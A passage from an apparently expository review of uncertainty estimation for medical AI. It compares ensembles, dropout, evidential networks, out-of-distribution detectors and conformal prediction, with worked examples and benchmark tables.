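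The ranking changed again when ECE was calculated separately for each true class. The uncorrected ResNet ensemble had the lowest ECE on recordings without atrial fibrillation, at 0.013, and the same ensemble with temperature scaling had the lowest on recordings with it, at 0.083. Every method had a higher ECE on recordings with atrial fibrillation than overall. On recordings without it, ECE was lower than overall for the single networks, dropout and the ensembles, but higher for all the recalibrated versions. Some difference between the classes is unavoidable, even for a calibrated network. If it gives each person in a group a 30% chance of the disease, its answer for all of them is "healthy", which is right for everyone who is healthy and wrong for everyone who is ill.

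More worryingly, the network with the lowest ECE, AlexNet with dropout and isotonic regression, recognised only 36% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation, down from 54% before isotonic regression. Its accuracy on the other recordings rose from 86% to 95%. Isotonic regression had moved many scores below 0.5, the default cut-off. The AUROC stayed at 0.82, so a lower cut-off could recover most of the lost cases, and a doctor who used a treatment threshold suited to the disease would not be relying on 0.5. But a developer who compared only ECEs and kept the default cut-off would have chosen this detector.

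The second task was to estimate blood pressure. QUMPHY's *Report on developing methods on uncertainty quantification* (2026), from the European project behind the study, gives results for 51,720 recordings from 1,293 surgical patients, whose other recordings were in the training set. One measure was the normalised gap between predicted and actual error size, which for systolic pressure was 0.025 for the AlexNet ensemble and 0.085 for AlexNet with dropout. With ResNet, the ensemble had the larger gap, at 0.103 compared with 0.062 for dropout. This test set is far larger, so the reversal is better evidence that the choice between the two methods depends on the network.

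### Comparisons on medical images

The rankings are mixed for medical images too. Kurz and colleagues summarise a comparison by Filos and colleagues on photographs of the retina, which ranked methods by how much accuracy improved after setting aside the most uncertain cases. An ensemble of dropout networks did best, followed by dropout and ordinary ensembles, and variational inference did worse than all three. On microscope slides of breast cancer, Linmans and colleagues found that dropout was no better than the plain confidence score, ensembles beat both, and a single network with several output layers beat the ensembles. In another study of breast cancer slides, Thagaard and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks had the lowest ECE on all three datasets.

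In these studies, ensembles seem the safer choice, but their gains can be hard to establish. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained nine network designs on images of cervical cells and combined the two that ranked highest. Compared with the best single network, the pair had 17% lower log loss and a 43% smaller area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages the error rate over different shares of cases answered. However, none of the gains was statistically significant across 15 training runs, and the calibration data were not fully independent. Because the two networks had different designs, the result also may not apply to an ensemble of five copies of one design.

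The extra computation may help very little with the basic task of telling right answers from wrong ones. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 18 methods on ImageNet photographs, using the same 50-layer network design. They measured how well each method's uncertainty ranked wrong answers above right ones, and most methods came within 0.014 of an ordinary network's AUROC. The main exceptions were evidential networks, which learn a distribution over possible probabilities in a single pass.

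The size of the epistemic estimate also depends heavily on the method. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) applied three methods to networks that mark which pixels of an image belong to a tumour. Mean mutual information, which is meant to measure how much the model has yet to learn, was 0.002 with dropout, 0.013 with an ensemble and 0.019 with both combined. It made up about a fifth of total entropy with dropout and about three-fifths with the ensemble, so the two estimates can't both be right.

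### Shared blind spots

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same cases, so they can all make the same mistake. If every pneumonia patient in a training set was X-rayed with a portable machine, five networks may all learn to recognise the machine, and they will agree confidently about a healthy patient X-rayed with it. Adding members would not help. If the members' errors have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging $M$ of them leaves a share of that variance equal to

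$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}$$

At a correlation of 0.8, five members leave 84% of the variance, and even an infinite number would leave 80%.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried giving each network different data by training it on a random resample of the cases, but this made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and neural networks usually perform better with more data. Resampling would not have removed the portable machines either, since they appear in every resample. Dropout has the same weakness, probably to a greater degree. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites an argument that ensembles generally outperform dropout because their members are less correlated. But that argument does not show that agreement among an ensemble's members is evidence that they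 are right.

### Disagreement that depends on a setting

With dropout, the uncertainty estimate depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Suppose one unit adds a fixed amount to a logit, and the network scales up the surviving units to keep the average unchanged. Switching that unit off at random produces a variance proportional to $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the dropout rate. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by nine, even with the same training data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues object that a dropout rate fixed in advance does not give a sensible approximation to a true posterior, which must depend on the data.

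The objection is weaker in practice than this calculation suggests. The network trains with dropout on, so its weights adapt to both the data and the rate. Gal and Ghahramani also treat the rates as adjustable parts of $q$, and a developer can choose the rate with the lowest log loss on held-out cases. This improves the average prediction but does not ensure that the spread matches the true epistemic uncertainty. Dropout also tends to mark large regions of an image as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes.

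Ensembles have a similar hidden setting, the scale of their random starting weights. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses linear models with more weights than training cases, so that many different solutions fit the data perfectly. Training never changes the part of the starting weights that the data do not constrain. The variance of the members' predictions on a new case is therefore proportional to the variance of their starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights quadruples it. In Young's experiment with 60 weights and 20 cases, the variance matched the correct Bayesian value only when the starting scale equalled the scale of the prior. Real networks are not linear and developers often stop training early, so the exact formula won't carry over, but the problem probably remains.

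### Two estimates that rise and fall together

Expected entropy and mutual information tend to rank inputs similarly, which suggests that they don't measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues calculated both for twelve methods on ImageNet, including dropout, ensembles and the Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

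The correlation may come from the images themselves. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones, so a network has less experience of them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be high. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure this effect by comparing models' epistemic estimates, from a related way of splitting the uncertainty, with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The correlation between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a score for how far an image lies from the training data was only 0.15. The images therefore explain part of the correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty estimate, but apparently not most of it.

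*VOLTA* (2026) cites a more favourable 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, in which ensembles separated the two uncertainties better than dropout and two other methods. This is consistent with the ImageNet findings, because the best of four methods can still separate them poorly. A hospital that wants to send ambiguous cases for more tests and unfamiliar ones to a specialist should not rely on the entropy split to tell them apart.

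### Is the division well defined?

Some recent critics think better estimates would not solve the problem, because "epistemic" and "aleatoric" have no single meaning. *Position* (2025) compares several definitions of epistemic uncertainty. If it means disagreement between models, the pair with probabilities of 1 and 0 has the maximum. If it means the number of models still plausible, the same pair has very little, since only two remain. A third definition depends on how far the case is from the training data, which we cannot tell from the pair's answers. Aleatoric uncertainty is not fixed either, since a new measurement can reduce it, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes.

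*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. In its account, mutual information only estimates how far a model's entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and the estimate can be badly wrong when the model has seen few cases. Mutual information can still help developers choose which cases to label next, perhaps because it tracks what a model would learn from one more case better than what it would learn in the long run.

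The paper instead starts with the decision and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. In the earlier example, missing a sick patient has a loss of 19 and treating a healthy one has a loss of 1. For a patient with a 50% risk, the best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 5% risk, either action has an expected loss of 0.95. The decision is therefore harder at 5%, even though entropy is highest at 50%. This definition fits medicine well, but it still needs trustworthy probabilities, and someone still has to set the losses.

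Young disputes the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data can remove. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray either always means disease in children or never does, and nobody knows which. The shadow has no bearing on disease in adults, and all the training patients are adults. For a child with the shadow, the chance of disease is 50% and the uncertainty is 1 bit. All of it is mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, so it counts as epistemic. Yet a million more adult X-rays would not reduce it, while learning whether one child with the shadow has the disease would remove it completely. Young proves from an abstract version of this example that the standard measure and the standard definition cannot both be right.

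Many researchers would reply that by "reducible" they meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same kind. Young accepts that most would say this, but notes that the division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty then depends on which data someone can collect. Many working systems are also built on the stricter definition, in which more of the same data must reduce epistemic uncertainty. For example, some respond to high epistemic uncertainty by gathering more cases from the usual source.

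An ensemble can miss this kind of uncertainty altogether. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of the problem, with exceptions in 10% of cases. The correct mutual information was 0.53 bits throughout. The networks' estimate fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because all eight had learned to answer 50%. That answer is the right probability given the information available to the networks, so it would pass a calibration check and no recalibration would change it. But the split would classify the child's case as pure chance, and a developer who believed it would see no reason to collect X-rays of children.

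## Can a single network recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for every prediction, and its members can still all make the same prediction with high confidence on a case unlike anything in their training data. It would take less computation for one network to flag, in a single pass, an X-ray that differs from its training images. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. The ordinary confidence score doesn't identify them reliably, and researchers have proved how badly it can fail for the most common kind of network.

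### High confidence far from the data

Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The points where ReLUs switch between the two divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and the logits are linear functions of the input within each region. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data in almost every direction.

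The argument takes an input $x$ and multiplies all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. As there are only finitely many, the scaled input eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the logit for label $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If no two labels share the same $v_k$, the largest logit pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, except in a few special directions. Suppose there are two labels and the gap between their logits is $0.5\alpha - 1$. The score is then 0.5 at $\alpha = 2$, 0.98 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the gap by a constant and the gap still grows without limit.

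Pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot be scaled up without limit and the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the resulting images.

Their results on ordinary photographs were less extreme. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten categories. But a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the test photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

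Hein and colleagues then trained the network to give low confidence to noise images, including the versions that had made it most confident. Its average confidence dropped to 0.26 on the house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to the training images but of different objects. New content was much harder to handle in images that looked like the training images than in images that looked different, and medical images raise the same difficulty.

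### Networks that preserve distance

Some classifiers become unsure about inputs far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Such methods tend to work poorly on raw images, so *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) attaches a similar output layer to the features of a deep network.

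They begin with a worst-case argument. If the training data carry no information about the labels of unfamiliar inputs, the safest prediction for such an input gives all $K$ labels the same probability. The best overall prediction is then a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = P(\text{familiar})\; p_{\text{network}}(y \mid x) + P(\text{unfamiliar})\,\frac{1}{K}$$

If there are two labels, the pneumonia score is 0.95, and the image has a 60% chance of being familiar, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Using it requires some measure of how far the image is from the network's training data.

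Liu and colleagues' method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), makes two changes to an ordinary network. One prevents very different images from ending up with the same features, because no output layer could distinguish them if they did. Many modern networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. SNGP limits the weights so that a change in a block's input changes the correction by at most $c$ times as much, where $c$ is less than 1. Each block can therefore shrink the distance between two images by a factor of at most $1-c$ and stretch it by at most $1+c$. With ten blocks and $c = 0.1$, the final distance is between 0.35 and 2.6 times the original. With $c = 0.5$, it is between 0.001 and 58 times the original, which is a very weak guarantee. Liu and colleagues still prefer fairly loose limits, because strict ones would leave the network unable to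 learn much.

The other change replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from the training cases. If the only training case is noise-free and lies at distance $d$ from the input in the feature space, the variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the case itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. High variance moves the label probabilities closer to equal. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP and reports that this change adds little computing time. In its tests on images and text, SNGP consistently beat other single-network methods at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

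The theory assumes a distance measure that puts meaningfully different images far apart, but pixel distance does not do this reliably. Two chest X-rays that differ only by a small pneumothorax have almost identical pixels. A network that preserved pixel distance would keep them close together, so its variance could stay low for the X-ray with the pneumothorax even if no training image contained one.

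Early medical results for Gaussian processes were not encouraging. Kurz and colleagues describe two studies of diabetic eye disease. In one, the uncertainty was about the same for true and false positives. In the other, Monte Carlo dropout was better at identifying cases to set aside. But both studies tested whether uncertainty predicts errors, which is different from recognising unfamiliar inputs, because a photograph very similar to the training images can still be hard to classify.

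### Evidential networks

For each label $k$, an evidential network produces an amount of evidence $e_k$, which is zero or more. These amounts set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of label $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty, which is 1 when there is no evidence. The table shows three patients who might have pneumonia, tuberculosis or neither. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the pneumonia probability under the Dirichlet distribution.

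| Patient | Evidence | Probabilities | $u$ | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous case | 9, 9, 9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Unfamiliar case | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

A softmax network could give the ambiguous and unfamiliar patients the same scores, but the evidential output separates them in a single pass. This has made the method popular in medicine. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Lechuga López, Elsharief and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in eye imaging, surgery and prostate cancer grading.

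The difficulty is in the training. Labels can teach a network how often patients of some kind have pneumonia, but no label records how uncertain the network ought to be. Developers typically minimise a loss such as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[-\log \pi_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\bigr)$$

The first term is the log loss on the true label $y$, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. The second penalises departures from complete ignorance, and the developer chooses its strength $\lambda$.

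*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines losses of this kind using a coin with an unknown bias. Without the penalty, spreading the distribution only raises the average loss, so the loss is always lowest with complete certainty about the bias, even after ten tosses. With the penalty, the reported uncertainty depends heavily on $\lambda$. In simulations with 100 tosses of a fair coin, changing only $\lambda$ moved the reported uncertainty from 0 to 9.7, on a scale with a maximum of about 10.

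Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues, but reached a similar conclusion by a cleaner route. If a patient's true label probabilities are $\eta_k$, the loss above is lowest at

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}$$

The number of training cases does not appear in this formula, so training on more patients would not change the uncertainty $u$. The choice of $\lambda$ does change it. For true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, setting $\lambda = 0.1$ gives parameters of 8, 3 and 2 and a $u$ of 0.23. Setting $\lambda = 0.01$ gives 71, 21 and 11, and $u$ falls to 0.03. The total evidence is $1/\lambda$ for every familiar patient, so a perfectly trained network would give them all the same $u$. When Shen and colleagues trained real networks on more and more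 data, accuracy rose but the epistemic estimate hardly changed.

A different test compares an evidential network's uncertainty estimates with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary when developers retrain it on fresh data. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) measured this variation by retraining 100 times on simulated data. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from it, especially where there were no training data, and none of the values of $\lambda$ they tried fixed this.

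These results show that $u$ does not measure how much a network has yet to learn. It might still rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, since that requires only the right order, and Jürgens and colleagues think this explains why evidential networks often do well in detection tests. Kurz and colleagues describe chest X-ray studies in which setting aside the cases with the highest evidential uncertainty clearly improved the AUROC on the rest. But the formula for $\alpha_k$ holds only for inputs like the training data. For other inputs, the loss does not constrain the evidence unless developers add unfamiliar examples to the training set, so even a correct ranking is not guaranteed.

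Shen and colleagues propose fixing this by training many networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This method beat most other evidential methods on small photographs. The final network still needs only one pass for each patient, but training takes more computation than training a single evidential network directly, and the final network can only be as good as the ensemble it copies.

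### Scoring the logits or the features

Out-of-distribution detectors usually leave the trained network alone and calculate an extra score from its logits or features. The simplest uses the ordinary confidence score. Another uses the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 4 and 1 give the same confidence, 0.953, as logits of 14 and 11. Their energies are −4.05 and −14.05, so a detector based on energy would rate the second input as much more familiar. Energy uses information that softmax discards, but it is still unreliable in ReLU networks. As an input moves far from the data, the largest logit often grows without limit, which makes the input look extremely familiar.

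Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance from a class with average features $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

where $h(x)$ is the input's list of features. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more when the feature rarely varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to $D^2$ for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10. A method called ViM combines the energy with the size of the deviation in directions where the training images barely vary.

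### No detector works without assumptions

Suppose a detector uses one measurement, which lies between 0 and 1 in every training image. At one hospital, unfamiliar images have values above 1, so the best rule flags anything above 1. At another, unfamiliar images have values between 0.8 and 1 and outnumber the familiar ones in that range, so the best rule flags anything above 0.8. The training data are the same for both hospitals, so a method that learns only from those data has to produce the same rule for both, and that rule will be wrong for at least one.

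Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input well. They note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. The results rule out a universal detector in those settings, but a developer who knows that the likely mistakes are images of the wrong body part and failed exposures can still build a detector for those.

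Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker guarantee. Roughly, the strong guarantee requires a single number of training cases to be enough for every possible problem, while the weaker one lets the number depend on the problem. This helps the theory but is less useful to a hospital, which would not know whether it had collected enough cases.

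### Medical benchmarks, easy and hard

The difficulty of detection depends mostly on what counts as unfamiliar. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) includes a test that treats abdominal CT scans as familiar and other kinds of image, such as chest X-rays, as unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also includes a harder test, in which some classes, such as a disease, are left out of training and must then be detected in images from the same collection.

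The broadest comparison is *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 detectors on three tasks. The networks classified cells on tumour slides, instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and brain MRI scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The "near" unfamiliar images included other types of cancer, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours. The "far" ones came from another field, such as cervical cells, cataract surgery or heart scans. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones, with near cases first.

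| Detector | Tumour slides | Surgery | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
| Energy | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.70 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| ViM | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

On near cases, the confidence score was barely better than chance, and Monte Carlo dropout did no better. With a cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images, the confidence score would accept an average of 92% of the near cases, and ViM would accept 49%. Detectors that use features did better than those that use only logits, which is the reverse of the usual result on everyday photographs. A developer who picked a detector from a general benchmark could therefore easily pick a bad one.

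An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. This happened in the surgery task. When the network labelled an instrument a "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on videos from its own hospital but 94% on videos of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which showed different instruments.

The many-layer Mahalanobis detector seems much better at detecting a new scanner than a new disease. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its strong results may mislead, because it uses early layers of the network, which respond to simple properties such as colour and edges, and most of the unfamiliar images came from other scanners or laboratories. It separated slides almost perfectly when the species, cancer, scanner and laboratory all differed, but its performance fell sharply when only the type of cancer differed. Developers had also tuned its weights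 on examples of unfamiliar images, which a hospital facing an unknown disease would not have.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

The surgery task also shows why detecting unfamiliar images, even perfectly, is not the same as detecting errors. Its far cases included pictures of polyps in the bowel, which the network labelled "no instrument" with higher confidence than when it gave that label to frames from its own videos. A detector should flag these pictures as unfamiliar, but the label is presumably right for most of them. Similarly, light surgical smoke made some frames differ from the training images, but it often covered only parts of the picture that contained no instrument.

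A network can also mislabel familiar images. On test scans from its own collection, the Alzheimer's network had an F1 score of only 0.74 (a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms). ViM separated those scans almost perfectly from scans showing strokes and tumours, but that doesn't help a person with early Alzheimer's disease whose brain looks healthy.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images, 50 of them unfamiliar, and mislabels 30% of the unfamiliar images and 10% of the rest. It makes 15 errors on unfamiliar images and 95 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 50, including 35 that the network labelled correctly, and would miss 95 of the 110 errors. It could still be worth using if the 15 errors it catches are the most dangerous ones, such as errors on images of a disease that is not among the network's labels.

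## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not measure how often the network is wrong on familiar ones. Conformal prediction lets a developer choose an error rate in advance, and it works with any network, however poor. The drawback is that it returns a prediction set, which may contain several labels instead of one. Coverage here means the share of patients whose set contains the true label, which differs from its meaning in selective prediction. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s.

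### The algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. The developer needs a trained network and a calibration set, which consists of held-out labelled cases. With $n$ = 1,000 such cases and an accepted miss rate of $\alpha$ = 5%, the steps are:

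1. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the network does badly on it. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax share of the true label.
2. Sort the 1,000 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the cut-off. Here 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, so the cut-off is the 951st smallest score.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score of every possible label, and output every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

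If the 951st smallest score is 0.92, the set includes every label to which the network gives a share of at least 0.08. A patient with shares of 0.95 for pneumonia, 0.03 for tuberculosis and 0.02 for normal gets the set {pneumonia}. A patient with shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the same labels gets all three.

The proof of coverage needs one assumption, that the 1,000 calibration cases and the new patient are exchangeable. This means that every order of the 1,001 cases is equally likely, as it is when they are all random draws from one population. The score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. The set contains the true label exactly when that score is no higher than the 951st smallest calibration score, which happens when its rank is 951 or less. So

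$$P(\text{true label in set}) = \frac{951}{1001} = 0.95005 \ge 0.95$$

Ties between scores can only raise this figure.

The proof does not assume that the network is accurate. If the scores were random noise, each label would be in each set with probability about 0.95, so sets in a three-label task would average 2.85 labels. The guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be useless. A better network or a better score makes the sets smaller.

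The choice of score also affects which patients' true labels the sets miss. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too little and easy ones too much. They describe an alternative called adaptive prediction sets, which adds labels, starting with the most probable, until their total share reaches the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, the patient with shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would get the first two labels.

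### An average over calibration sets and patients

The 95% is an average over both the random choice of calibration cases and the random choice of the next patient. A hospital draws only one calibration set, and its long-run coverage depends on that draw. Vovk worked out how much this coverage varies. It usually lies between 93.6% and 96.3% with 1,000 calibration cases, but can easily be anywhere from 90% to 98% with 100. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes.

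Because coverage is an average over patients, it can be much lower in some groups than in others. If the sets cover 97% of patients in nine tenths of the population and 77% in the rest, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. Among 1,000 patients, the sets miss 27 of the 900 in the larger group and 23 of the 100 in the smaller one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that coverage could even be 0% for patients under 25, as long as it was high enough among older patients to compensate.

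Conformal prediction can meet its coverage target and still fail every patient with a rare disease, even without any unusual subgroup. Suppose 2% of patients are ill and a network gives every patient a 0.99 probability of being healthy. About 980 of the 1,000 calibration scores are then 0.01, so the cut-off is 0.01 and every patient gets the set {healthy}. Coverage is 98%, above the target, but the set is wrong for everyone who is ill.

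Single-label sets can be wrong more than 5% of the time even when overall coverage is 95%. Suppose a two-label classifier gives both labels to 500 of 1,000 patients and one label to the other 500, and 50 of the 1,000 sets miss the true label. A set with both labels cannot be wrong, so all 50 misses are among the single-label sets, and 10% of those are wrong. If 800 patients got both labels, 25% of the single-label sets would be wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size. Selective prediction addresses the different problem of bounding the error rate of single answers.

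When a network is very accurate, the algorithm can give some patients an empty set. If a two-label network is right for 99% of patients, giving everyone its top label would cover 99%, so the algorithm leaves some sets empty to bring coverage down to about 95%.

### Why no method can cover every individual

A patient would want a prediction set with a 95% chance of containing the true label among people with exactly the same measurements. One method achieves this for everybody by listing every label for a random 95% of patients and none for the rest, but its sets carry no information about the true label.

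No method can do better than this if it must work for every possible population and the measurements vary continuously, so that no exact combination recurs. Barber and colleagues credit the result to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof that also covers classification.

In a three-label task, a method that covers every individual in every population at least 95% of the time must produce sets that average at least 2.85 labels, as they did with random noise. To see why, imagine a second population that matches the real one, except that one person in a million has a particular X-ray and all of those people have tuberculosis. In this population, the method must include tuberculosis for that X-ray at least 95% of the time. But a sample of 1,000 cases has at most a 0.1% chance of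 including any of the extra people, and otherwise it looks just like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore include tuberculosis for that X-ray at least 94.9% of the time in the real population too. Making the extra group rarer brings this figure as close to 95% as one likes. The same argument applies to every label and every X-ray, so the method must include each of the three labels at least 95% of the time.

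The second population is strange, and a doctor might fairly object that nearly identical X-rays usually carry similar risks. The theorem would not apply under that assumption, but conformal prediction was attractive because it needed no assumptions about the disease. Methods that come closer to individual coverage add assumptions of this kind. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method that requires the scores to follow a mixture distribution.

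Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one tenth of the patients, the miss rate there would be 0.5% × 10 = 5%. They proved that, for predictions of a number such as a fall in blood pressure, no method can do essentially better. Ranges with 99.5% coverage are usually much wider than ranges with 95% coverage.

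### What coverage by subgroup costs

Conformal prediction can give the full coverage guarantee to each of a modest number of subgroups chosen in advance. The developer runs the algorithm separately in each subgroup, so men under 25, for example, have their own calibration cases and cut-off. As with separate recalibration, small subgroups require a lot of labelled data. Getting 1,000 calibration cases from a subgroup that makes up 1% of patients takes about 100,000 labelled patients. If a subgroup has fewer than 19 calibration cases and the miss rate is 5%, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so everyone in the subgroup gets every label.

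Calibrating by true label works similarly and solves the problem of the missed 2%. The developer compares a patient's score for "ill" only with the scores of calibration patients who were ill. At least 95% of ill patients will then have "ill" in their set. But at a prevalence of 2%, only about 20 of 1,000 calibration patients are ill, and with 20 the cut-off is the largest of their scores. One atypical or mislabelled patient could therefore determine how often "ill" appears in everyone's sets.

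In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured what this does to set sizes. They used hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database, divided into subgroups by race, sex and insurance, and microscope images of breast tissue, divided by the four tissue classes. The records task reported below seems to be sorting patients into three categories by how soon they reached intensive care. The target coverage was 90%, and the gap is how far the subgroups' coverage was from 90% on average, in either direction.

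| Calibration | Records: coverage | Labels (of 3) | Gap | Breast images: coverage | Labels (of 4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients together | 90.8% | 1.23 | 27.1 points | 89.2% | 2.89 | 15.7 points |
| Every subgroup separately | 96.5% | 2.80 | 19.7 points | 97.4% | 3.87 | 11.6 points |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.8 points | 91.9% | 2.22 | 6.2 points |

When all patients were calibrated together, the prediction sets contained the true label for close to 90% of patients overall, but the rate was far from 90% in some subgroups. Calibrating each subgroup separately produced sets that included nearly every label for nearly every patient.

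The new method learns a few typical distributions of scores and describes each patient as a mixture of them. It then replaces each score with its percentile in that patient's mixture, so a score of 0.6 might be ordinary for one patient and extreme for another. Using a single cut-off on the percentiles preserves the overall coverage guarantee even if the distributions are learned badly. Coverage within a subgroup has no fixed guarantee, and can fall short by as much as the distribution of the subgroup's percentiles differs from that of all patients.

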